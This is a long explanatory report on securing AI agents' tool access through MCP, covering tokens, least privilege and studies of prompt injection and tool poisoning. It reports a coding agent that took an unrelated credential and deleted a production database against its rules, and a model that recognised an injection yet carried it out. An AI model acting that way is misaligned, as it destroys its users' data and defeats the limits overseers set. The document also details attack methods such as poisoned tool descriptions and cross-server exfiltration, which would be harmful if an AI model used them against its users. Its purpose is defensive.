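# Giving AI agents access to tools: permissions, hostile inputs, rate limits and the power to shut them off

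## How an AI agent reaches outside tools

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The model, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces text. To search the web, look up a customer or pay out money, the agent needs tools, which are outside functions it can use. Each use is a tool call, a structured request with its parameters. The tool layer is everything between the model's output and the outside system. It consists of the software that runs the model, the servers that offer tools, the credentials needed to use them, and the gateways where a company can inspect or block a call.

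An AI agent with a payment tool can send money to the wrong person, where a chatbot using the same model would only write a wrong answer. The cause is sometimes a flaw in the tool layer rather than the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that every component of an agent gives attackers more to target. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access.

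### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle its support email. The agent has access to the mailbox, a customer database, web search and a service that refunds money to a customer's card. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund.

The host program, which is the software that runs the model in a loop, assembles the text the model will read, known as its context. That text holds the shop's instructions, the customer's email and a description of every tool: its name, what it does and which parameters it accepts. The model first requests a database lookup to find the order. With the order in its context, it writes a second tool call, something like this:

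```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "58213", "amount": 42.00}}
```

So far the request is only text, and no money has moved. The host program extracts the request from the model's output and passes it to a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents. The tool server checks the parameters and sends a refund request to the payment company's system, along with a token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service. The tool server passes the payment system's response back to the host program, which adds a line to the model's context confirming a refund of 42.00. The model reads that line and writes its next call, a reply to the customer.

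The confirmation is added to the same context as the shop's instructions and the customer's email. Labels mark the source of each passage, but the model reads all of it as text, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to treat an email or a database entry as information rather than as instructions. Failures are also returned as text. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the most widely used way of connecting agents to tools, recommends that host programs pass any tool error to the model so that it can correct the request and try again.

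Six parties have a hand in that one refund.

| Party | Its part in the shop's case |
|---|---|
| User | The support employee who sets the agent to work and answers its questions |
| Deploying company | The shop, which picks the tools, writes the instructions and grants permissions |
| Model provider | Runs the model that writes the tool calls |
| Host-program vendor | Supplies the software that passes calls on and can ask a person to confirm them |
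| Tool provider | The mail, search or payment company that runs a tool server and the system behind it |
| Identity provider | Runs the login service that establishes who someone is and which groups they belong to |

One firm can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for instance, provides both the Claude models and host programs such as Claude Code, and the shop may well run its own database server. The table omits the customer because the customer doesn't direct the agent, although the agent reads the customer's email.

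Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host program keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the information it needs. This protects the customer's privacy, but it also means that the payment company sees only a request to refund 42.00 on order 58213 and can't tell whether the kettle was broken.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to build these connections one at a time. Connecting the shop's agent to four services took four pieces of code, and a developer using a different host program had to write them again. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how host programs find and call tools. The protocol's *What is MCP?* page compares it to USB-C, which uses one plug in place of many. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has looked after the standard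 since December 2025.

The official overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), calls the host program the "host" and the tool server the "server". The third participant, the "client", is a component inside the host program that maintains the connection to one server, so an agent with four servers has four clients. A server can run on the same machine as the host program or elsewhere on the internet. For example, the shop might keep its database server in its own office while the payment company runs the refund server in a data centre.

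The bigger change from older practice is that the agent finds its tools while it is running. The client asks the server for a list, the server returns each tool's name, description and accepted parameters, and the host program merges the lists from all its servers into one catalogue for the model. The organization running the agent doesn't have to write code for each tool. In a fixed integration, a developer reads the documentation, chooses a function and writes the call, and the agent's abilities stay the same until somebody edits the code. Under MCP, the tool provider controls the list, and the specification allows it to change over time. A server can announce a change, but only to clients that have asked for such notices, and delivery isn't guaranteed. When a notice arrives, the host program typically fetches the new list, and the model gains new abilities in the middle of its work.

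Whoever runs the server supplies the descriptions in that list, and the model reads them, so an attacker may hide instructions there (tool poisoning). Servers can now supply much more text than these descriptions. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) introduced a test version of a feature that lets a server provide "skills", written guidance for longer jobs, alongside its tools. Skills update with the server, and the user has nothing to install. The shop would get the payment company's latest refund procedure automatically, but its agent would also be following instructions that the payment company can change at any time.

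The US National Security Agency had already warned about silent changes of this sort in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026. It said that a server users have already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without anyone approving the change, and that users often don't learn of it. The MCP specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it leaves the design of any confirmation screen to the host program's vendor.

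The same NSA document calls MCP the de facto standard, and usage figures support that. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Both maintain the protocol, and downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level, though the January level may have been low.

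On 5 December, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) listed 78,140 servers and gave installation figures for 24,806 of them. For most of the others, outsiders don't know whether anyone uses them. Ten listings accounted for about 65 percent of all measured installations.

The French developer site Developpez reports in *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* that Perplexity's technology chief, Denis Yarats, announced in March 2026 that the company was dropping MCP internally in favour of ordinary web interfaces. It also reports that the infrastructure company Cloudflare published a harsh technical critique. MCP's maintainers overhauled the protocol in July so that each request stands alone and any copy of a server can handle it. According to the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026), Cloudflare supported the new version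 from its first day.

### Tokens, scopes and OAuth

The refund went through because the tool server held a token that the payment system accepted. Every token has a scope, which is the set of actions and data it permits. For example, a token might permit reading orders but not changing them. Most tokens in this setting are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so someone who steals one can use it without a password.

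OAuth is the usual procedure for giving a program such a token without giving it a password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out a version for remote servers. In the shop's case, the host program first contacts the mailbox server without a token. The server rejects the request and directs the program to an authorization server, which issues its tokens. The host program then opens a browser window, where a shop employee signs in and approves a set of scopes. The authorization server gives the host program an access token and sometimes a refresh token, which the program can use to get a new access token when the old one expires, typically without involving the employee again.

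From then on, the host program attaches the access token to every request. The mailbox server must check that the token is valid and was issued for this server. It answers an expired or invalid token with a 401 error, and a token whose scope is too narrow with a 403 error. After a 403, the host program can ask for wider scope.

A tool server must not accept or pass along tokens issued for another service. The refund server therefore needs a separate credential for the payment system behind it, and a refund can depend on two credentials with different owners, scopes and expiry dates.

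Larger companies often move the approval step to their identity provider. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes how an administrator can authorise a connection once and employees then inherit access through their existing groups. This saves employees from approving each connection themselves, but it also means that those who work with the agent may never have looked at a list of what it can do.

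The July revision tightened several of these checks, but authorization is still optional in MCP. Two months earlier, the NSA observed that many implementations leave out authentication. It also criticised the protocol for not specifying how to handle token refresh, reuse and revocation (making a token invalid before it expires).

Even a well-guarded token shows only what its holder may do, not whether anyone wanted a particular action taken. Google gave that as its reason for rebuilding the way agents reach Gmail and its other office services. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, the company said its older interfaces date from a time when "a valid OAuth token implied user intent." That was a fair assumption when a person clicked "send", but an agent may send a message because of something it read.

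### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are both attacks on the model, and they are often confused. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or rules forbid. Prompt injection plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

If a support employee coaxes a shop's model into drafting a threatening letter to a customer, against its rules, that is a jailbreak, and the employee is the attacker. An incoming email might instead contain a passage, invisible on screen, whose writer poses as the shop's manager and asks the agent to forward last month's orders to an outside address. If the agent complies, that is prompt injection. The attacker is whoever wrote the passage, and the employee is one of the victims.

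The request may look ordinary and be a problem only because an attacker made it. The agent might forward orders to the shop's accountant every week, so forwarding them breaks no rule, and a filter that looks for forbidden content won't catch the request. An attacker can also plant text in an email that tries to talk the model out of its rules.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that web search, like email, puts outsiders' text in front of the model. Any page the shop's agent opens while looking up a kettle's warranty could contain hostile instructions.

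### Where harm comes from

Some harm starts with the agent's own mistakes. The model might confuse two customers with the same surname, read 42.00 as 420.00, or take "sort this out" as permission to refund a whole year of orders. It may also reach its goal in a way nobody intended. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. Better models and clearer instructions help directly with these problems, because they come from the model's own decisions.

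Attackers don't have to go through the model. If someone copies the refund server's credential from a badly protected file, they can call the payment system directly, and the model's good behaviour can't prevent it. The guidance describes a scenario similar to the shop's, in which the attacker doesn't need to trick the model either. An organisation lets an agent triage support tickets, adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on earlier permission checks, and the attacker moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

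When an attacker works through the model, the model's good behaviour gives the shop only limited protection, because the model has only text to go on. A forged database record showing that a customer returned a kettle looks the same in the model's context as a true one, and an honest human clerk would also give a refund based on it.

Outside services can also fail or change. Suppose the payment company's system makes the refund, but the connection drops before the confirmation gets back. The model receives an error and tries again, as the specification encourages, so the customer is refunded twice and gets 84.00. Retrying was reasonable given the information the model had. The fix belongs in the tool layer, where the refund service should detect a repeated request and pay only once. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't directly enforce this and that developers often overlook it.

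A service can also disrupt an agent's work while operating as its owner intends. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that from 1 February 2027 agents must reach Gmail and Google's other office services through Google's own MCP servers or its command-line tool. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, found that the Gmail server can search mail, read it and create drafts, but only Google's partners can use its tools for sending. If the shop's agent now answers customers through Gmail's older interface and moves to that server without partner access, its replies will sit in the drafts folder until an employee sends them. Gerke's *Google zieht die Zügel an* reports that agents still using the older interfaces will get only the free tier's quota, whatever plan the company pays for.

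## Choosing which tools and permissions to grant

An AI agent chooses its actions as it runs, so it may use any permission it holds. An ordinary program usually leaves excess access unused because nobody wrote code to use it. The long-standing rule in computer security is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise limiting each permission to the exact resources, operations and period the job needs, and never letting an agent change its own privileges.

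### From a list of tools to a set of permissions

To apply the rule, the shop can list the tools, mark what each one can do, break up dangerous combinations, issue narrow tokens that expire soon, and keep its backups where the agent can't reach them.

The list has to name individual tools rather than services. The shop's agent uses four services, but a mailbox server may have separate tools for reading, sending and deleting, and the agent could get all of them unless someone switches some off. Such lists get long. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* summarises a 2026 white paper by the security vendor Noma Security, which found that a typical large company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents.

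Next the shop notes whether each tool reads private data, takes in content that outsiders wrote, sends data out, or changes something irreversibly. A web search sends data out as well as bringing it in, because the search terms reach another company. The customer database contains text from outsiders, because customers typed their own names and delivery notes into it. ForcedLeak, a weakness in the software company Salesforce's agent, let outsiders plant instructions in a customer record by typing them into a web form. When an employee asked the agent to process the record, the agent looked up sensitive data and sent it to an outside address.

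Two tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If an agent can read private data, takes in text from outsiders and can send data out, whoever writes the text may be able to get the data. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which addresses this risk, an agent should have at most two of three properties. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026) lists these as processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and either changing something or communicating externally, and says that most company security teams rely on the rule.

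Noma argues that the Rule of Two has already failed. In July 2025 a hacker slipped an instruction into Amazon Q's extension for the VS Code editor, telling the agent to wipe the local disk and delete cloud resources. The attack relied on untrusted input and the power to change things, but it didn't need private data, so an agent could obey the rule and still be exposed. Noma also cites a Replit coding agent that destroyed a live database holding more than 1,200 executive records that same month. This example is less convincing because no attacker was involved, and the rule is meant to limit prompt injection, not an agent's own mistakes.

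The shop should therefore look for untrusted content combined with any irreversible action, as well as for the combination that leaks data. It should also consider how much damage each tool could do if the agent makes a mistake. The table shows one reasonable set of choices for the support agent.

| Tool | Reads private data | Takes in untrusted content | Sends data out | Changes something irreversibly | What the shop grants |
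|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mailbox | Yes | Yes | No | No | The support inbox only |
| Send email | No | No | Yes | Yes | Replies only, to the address stored with the order |
| Delete email | No | No | No | Yes | No access |
| Look up customer | Yes | Yes | No | No | Read-only, and only the order in question |
| Edit customer record | Yes | No | No | Yes | No access |
| Search the web | No | Yes | Yes | No | No access; the shop stores warranty terms itself |
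| Issue refund | No | No | No | Yes | To the original card, up to the order's price, once an employee approves |

Reading the mailbox already exposes the agent to both private data and outsiders' text, so with any tool that sends data out, an attacker could get it to leak that data. The shop can't remove email, because the agent's job is to answer customers, but it can restrict the tool. If replies go only to the address stored with an order, and the lookup returns only that order, an attacker who writes in as a customer gets little beyond their own details. The shop needs both limits, because with an unrestricted lookup the attacker could get the agent to fetch other people's orders and include them in the reply. The tool server has to enforce these limits in code, since the model may not follow a written instruction.

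If the agent did need web search, the shop could give that tool to a second agent with no access to private data. The agencies recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them.

The shop then turns the last column into credentials. The mailbox token should open only the support inbox, and the database token should allow reading but not editing. The agencies advise replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, so that an old token found in a log no longer works. They also advise withdrawing any extra rights as soon as the sub-task that needed them ends. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, which makes it easier to tell the agent's actions from an employee's.

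A backup that the agent's credentials can delete protects the shop from a broken disk but not from the agent. The shop should keep its copies of the customer database under a separate login, in a place the agent can't read.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small American company, makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a popular AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. Some reports, including Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), date the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account that Saturday, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in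 Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation that programs can perform through Railway's API, including deleting storage.

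The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups there too, so the request deleted both.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. According to Crane, both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited it from running destructive commands unless asked. Press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", but a confession like this is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model writes it after the fact, when prompted. The token's excessive scope is better established, since Railway confirmed it.

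Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane helped its customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest customers were still paying through Stripe, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

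Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the customer has all its data back. The deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, whether or not a customer has set up backups, but Abdelwahab doesn't say outright that the recovery used them.

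Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that didn't work, and blamed Railway more, because its design exposed every customer with live data there. In the post, Crane called for confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself and tokens limited by operation, environment and resource, and said that written instructions to a model can't be the only safeguard. Critics on social media said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," as quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), Crane concedes that keeping a production key on a company computer was a mistake, but compares the suppliers' safeguards to car airbags that don't exist. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

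Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab describes tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and says a project token can cover a single environment. Railway also has an OAuth option for outside applications. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

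Both may be partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, project tokens are limited in where they work but not in which operations they permit. A token confined to staging should have prevented this deletion, but one for managing the production site's domains might still have allowed it.

Railway already knew that its API lacked a safeguard. Customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now allows the same 48 hours. Abdelwahab says that this incident therefore can't recur. That is true of the instant loss, but a broad token can still be used to take a database offline.

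A list of the agent's tools would probably not have revealed the danger, because none of them was for deleting storage. But the agent could read files and run commands, so it could use any credential it found. The list therefore also has to include the credentials the agent can reach.

### The confused deputy

The PocketOS agent misused its access without any outsider's involvement. But an outsider can also trick an agent into using its permissions to do something the outsider isn't permitted to do. A trusted program tricked in this way is called a confused deputy.

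May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives the example of an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. For convenience, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker couldn't have done directly. Because the agent acts under its own identity, the logs look legitimate and the company is slow to notice.

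In another of the agencies' examples, which involves no break-in, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, and nothing in the system checks whether the employee had the right to ask.

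One remedy is to limit the agent, on each request, to what the person asking is allowed to do. A trainee at the shop who can refund up to 50 then can't use the agent to refund 500. This doesn't help when the user has broad rights and the hostile request comes from someone else. An employee who can see every order might ask the agent to answer an email containing an attacker's instructions, and the agent would then act with that employee's full rights.

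Users of the tool server for GitHub, where programmers store and share code, gave its tools blanket access, according to the NSA. That access could cover reading and writing in all of a user's repositories (code projects), private and public. A malicious or compromised tool could therefore read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one without the user's knowledge, and the user's own permissions would allow every step. A token limited to the repository the user was working on would have prevented the copying. The NSA adds that MCP has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts, so whoever sets up the connection has to narrow the access at the service that issues the token.

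### How common broad access is

Most of the figures on this come from companies that sell security products. Noma's researchers sorted hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills by eight categories of risky capability. Security Boulevard reports that 76 percent of the servers in use at organisations had high-risk capabilities, and 60 percent could change data or system state. One in four popular servers let an agent run arbitrary code. Help Net Security reports that half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted input and had access to sensitive data, so installing one server can give a company all three of the capabilities that together allow data to leak.

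Noma counted what servers can do, not how often anyone has misused them. A tool can change data without causing irreversible damage. For example, anyone can delete an entry that a tool adds to a calendar. Noma's count therefore doesn't support Security Boulevard's conclusion that most company agents can cause irreversible damage.

Risky combinations of tools can also form across servers. *MCP Poses Security Risks* describes a study by Golan Yosef of Pynt, a firm that sells API security, that covered more than 280 popular servers. The measured risk rose from 9 percent with one server to 92 percent with ten. If each server carried an independent 9 percent risk, ten would give about 61 percent (1 − 0.91¹⁰). One explanation for the higher figure is that a server that takes in untrusted content becomes dangerous when combined with another that can act on that content. Reviewing each server separately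 misses the danger created by the combination.

The largest count of credential use comes from Astrix, which sells security for software identities. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Tal Skverer (2025) had an AI model read the introductory README files in 5,205 public code repositories. About 88 percent of the servers required credentials. About 53 percent relied on static ones, such as API keys, which typically work until someone cancels them, and only 8.5 percent used OAuth.

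The sample is smaller than it looks, because about 30 percent of the repositories turned out not to contain a real server. The AI model failed to classify the credentials of another 26 percent. Skverer favoured popular repositories and read documentation rather than code, so the October 2025 study shows what developers tell users to do, not what companies have actually set up. Alongside the study, Astrix released a free tool for storing such secrets and promoted its paid product in the same post. Still, the gap between 53 and 8.5 percent is wide enough that moderate errors in classification wouldn't reverse it. The study didn't measure how much those static keys permit. Skverer tried to separate tools that only read data from those that change it, but found that README files don't contain enough information to do so.

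The study also found that 79 percent of API keys reached the server through environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. This is common practice for ordinary software, but if an agent can run commands in the same environment, anyone who can influence the agent may get it to print the keys.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the company's red team, staff who attack systems to find weaknesses. They tested AI agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. When an agent proved exploitable, the team usually found some of the same four faults: anyone on the internal network could talk to the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, nothing restricted its outgoing connections, and it could read secrets in plain text. Several agents answered everyone on the network while holding one employee's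 credentials, which made them confused deputies that anyone there could use to act with that employee's access.

Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack. Where network rules blocked outgoing connections, the team had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable. They still often obtained credentials, because the agent could read the secrets and the testers got it to reveal them in the chat. NVIDIA concludes that an agent should never have access to long-lived secrets. If a task requires a credential, the agent should get a narrow, short-lived token, which the organisation running the agent should revoke when the task ends.

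NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or what share it broke into, so its findings show which faults recur but not how common they are. It also has a commercial interest, since the isolated environments it recommends include its own product, OpenShell.

### Low-risk tasks only, or wider use

The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is best read as a starting point. Taken literally, it would rule out the shop's agent, which reads personal data and moves money. But the agencies also explain how to handle high-impact actions, with human approval and credentials issued only at the moment of use. They base their caution on the present state of security practice and standards, and recommend starting small, widening access in phases and withdrawing it after failures. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, or whether the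 organisation could simplify or drop the task.

The argument for giving agents more access is that much of the valuable work requires it. NVIDIA gives the example of an agent that reads a bug report, writes and tests a fix, submits it and asks a person to review it. This agent needs to read code, change it and run programs. NVIDIA expects large productivity gains from such agents, and says developers favour general command tools because one can replace many specialised tools. For security, it still advises avoiding command tools wherever possible, so developers would have to build the specialised tools or give up some of the work.

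Neither NVIDIA nor the agencies quantify how much useful work an agent loses under narrow permissions, but some losses are clear from the shop's table. Without web search, the agent can't answer a question about a warranty the shop hasn't stored. Because it sees one order at a time, it can't help a customer who asks about two, or notice that the same person has reported five broken kettles. Employees have to handle those cases.

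Broad permissions also mean that someone has to watch the agent. Noma argues that broad capabilities remain manageable if a person approves nearly every risky action, which takes time, while a read-only agent can work with less supervision. Information Age cites a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by the security company Rubrik, in which roughly 86 percent said agents take more work to oversee than they save. These are opinions collected by a vendor, and the reported figures don't separate tightly restricted agents from the rest. But if the respondents are even partly right, narrow permissions can make an agent more useful, because employees don't have to check for actions it can't take.

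To measure the trade-off, the shop could start the agent with permission only to read and draft, and record every request that fails for lack of access. If many of those requests come from customers with two orders, the shop can let the lookup return all orders placed from one email address and leave the other permissions as they are.

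## Checking tools and the servers that supply them

Narrow permissions limit the damage a hostile tool can do, but the company still has to decide whether to trust the tool. The provider supplies text that the model reads and, if the server runs locally, code that runs on the company's computer. Someone has to check each server before connecting it and keep checking it afterwards, because servers change.

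### Hostile instructions in a tool's description

The software developer Simon Willison explains tool poisoning with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool also accepts a text parameter, and the tool's description contains an instruction to read a private file and put its contents in that parameter. The model follows the instruction, and the tool sends the contents to an outside address before returning the correct sum, so the user sees only that the addition worked.

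*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that MCP sets no length limit on a tool description and no rules for its content. Parameter descriptions reach the model in the same way, so an attacker can hide instructions there too.

The host program loads these texts before the user has asked for anything, and the instructions in them can stay inactive for a long time. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a poisoned tool that makes the model forward the whole conversation once the user types an everyday phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could instead use text that looks like an API key or a bank detail as the trigger, so that the attack starts only when the conversation contains something worth stealing.

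A hostile tool can influence an agent through its description alone, so it may not appear in a company's log of the agent's tool calls. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of descriptions that steer an agent away from the tool it needs and towards a legitimate, more powerful one. In the paper's example, a user asks to read a file and the agent overwrites a security key. One model drafted the descriptions, other models tested whether they worked and whether a detector noticed them, and the first model then revised them.

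The automated descriptions succeeded in 84.2 percent of cases on GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 48.2 percent for hand-written ones. In the best case for the attacker, detectors flagged only 0.3 percent. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and the success rate was 7.4 percent on the small Qwen3-8b with its reasoning switched off. When Qwen3-32b reasoned before acting, the rate rose from 28.8 to 69.9 percent.

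### The WhatsApp demonstration

The NSA's main example of one server influencing how an agent uses another comes from Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool server and to their own server, which offered a "fact of the day" tool. This tool had a harmless description when the user installed and approved it.

The researchers had programmed their server to supply a different description of its fact-of-the-day tool from the second launch onwards. The new description instructed the model to replace the recipient with the attacker's number and add the user's earlier chats whenever it sent a WhatsApp message. The host program loaded this description without telling the user. The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, but when the user asked it to send an ordinary message, it sent the chat history to the attacker, using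 the trusted server and the permissions the user had given it.

In the original account, the coding program Cursor showed the user a confirmation box with an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a message reading "Hi". The stolen chats were on the same line, but the user had to scroll right to see them. This is more worrying than the version in NSA guidance, in which the data leaves without the user being notified or giving approval. A second launch of the server was also enough to trigger the switch, which the guidance places after the server's "second usage".

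This demonstration shows that approving a server once, and even approving each call, can fail when the host program hides what has changed. Invariant Labs, which ran the demonstration, sells protection for agents, and its result doesn't show how often criminals use the method. The company also extracted the user's contacts with hostile text in an incoming message, though that took more work.

### Clashing and imitated names

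Suppose the shop connects a new server that also offers a tool named `issue_refund`. Unless the host program distinguishes between the two tools, the agent may send refund requests to the wrong server. The NSA reports that some systems look up tool names in public registries as well as in the company's own code, and that attackers have used matching names to get their own code loaded. Many MCP clients have no way to specify exactly which tool to call.

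An attacker can also publish a package whose name differs by one letter from a popular server's and wait for someone to mistype it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, list this among the main ways a hostile server reaches users, along with tampered dependencies, misleading tutorials and poorly vetted marketplaces. Of the 127 installation guides they surveyed, 73 percent told readers to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking that nobody had altered it.

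### Whether MCP makes attacks easier

Maloyan and Namiot also tested whether MCP itself adds risk. They ran 847 attack scenarios, most adapted from two existing benchmarks, against agents that used tools through MCP and agents that called equivalent tools directly. The hostile text and the prompting were the same in both conditions. They write in their summary that MCP raises attack success "by 23–41%", and their results show that this means percentage points rather than a proportional increase.

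| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Difference in points | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in data a server supplies | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 53% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 83% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 211% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 | 100% |

The headline range leaves out the smallest difference, 16.6 points. Overall, the success rate doubled.

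That doubling is a weak guide to current systems. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with five tool servers and the first version of the protocol. Maloyan and Namiot reported an increase of only 7 to 15 points when they compared their MCP results with the published results of earlier benchmarks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 version of the protocol also deprecates sampling, one of the routes they attacked, although a deprecated feature can stay in use for some time. Sampling let a server have the host program run the model on text the server supplied, and the model received that text as if the user had written it. Attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2 percent of the time.

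The finding about multiple servers is more useful, because agents still put text from all their servers into one context. Attacks succeeded 47.8 percent of the time when the agent's only server was hostile, and 78.3 percent of the time when it had five servers and one was hostile. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without the user's consent reduced cross-server attacks only from 61.3 to 47.2 percent.

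Blocking all data flow between servers reduced the attack success rate to 8.7 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 94.2 to 61.8 percent. Asking the user before each transfer let 31.7 percent of attacks succeed, and the agent completed 87.4 percent of tasks. Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension to MCP that asks the user by default, but they credit it with the 8.7 percent rate, which they measured with all data flow blocked. Their figures also assume that users read every request carefully.

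### Which models and frameworks resist poisoning

Most developers build host programs from a ready-made library called a framework. Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, tested whether the choice of framework affects an agent's resistance to poisoning. They tested 11 frameworks, and a direct connection to the model without a framework, with 18 models and 45 attacks, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Each agent had an honest server with five tools and a hostile server, and received an ordinary request. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's files and set up another server to record anything the agent sent out.

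Attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of the combinations that produced a result. In most of these successes the agent made the hostile call, but the researchers didn't see data leave. They confirmed theft of the secret in 255 cases, or 12.1 percent of the successes. That number is low partly because many attacks used tools on the hostile server that recorded the call and sent nothing further.

The model mattered far more than the framework. Attacks succeeded 0.4 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5, 12.4 percent against GPT-5.5 and 49.7 percent against Amazon Nova Pro. Newer and larger models weren't always safer. Attacks succeeded about twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted nearly every attack, but in four of the ten that succeeded, it identified the prompt injection in its reply and then carried it out anyway. The attacks came from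 published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones and may do worse against new ones.

In nine of the twelve set-ups, between 23.4 and 26.1 percent of attacks succeeded. None of the twelve set-ups checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 percent, because it does not register two tools with the same name, and 14 of the 45 attacks reused a legitimate name. In five other frameworks, a name clash would have made the connection fail or lose one of the tools, so the researchers' test code kept the hostile tool. Without that code, these failures might have stopped some of the attacks.

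Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of MCP's developer kit replied that the protection against changed descriptions is "host-side review of tool calls". The framework maker LangChain replied that its library should pass on a server's information unaltered. Microsoft and the German company deepset regard a connected server as one the user has already chosen to trust. Each position is defensible, but together they leave the checking to the company that deploys the agent.

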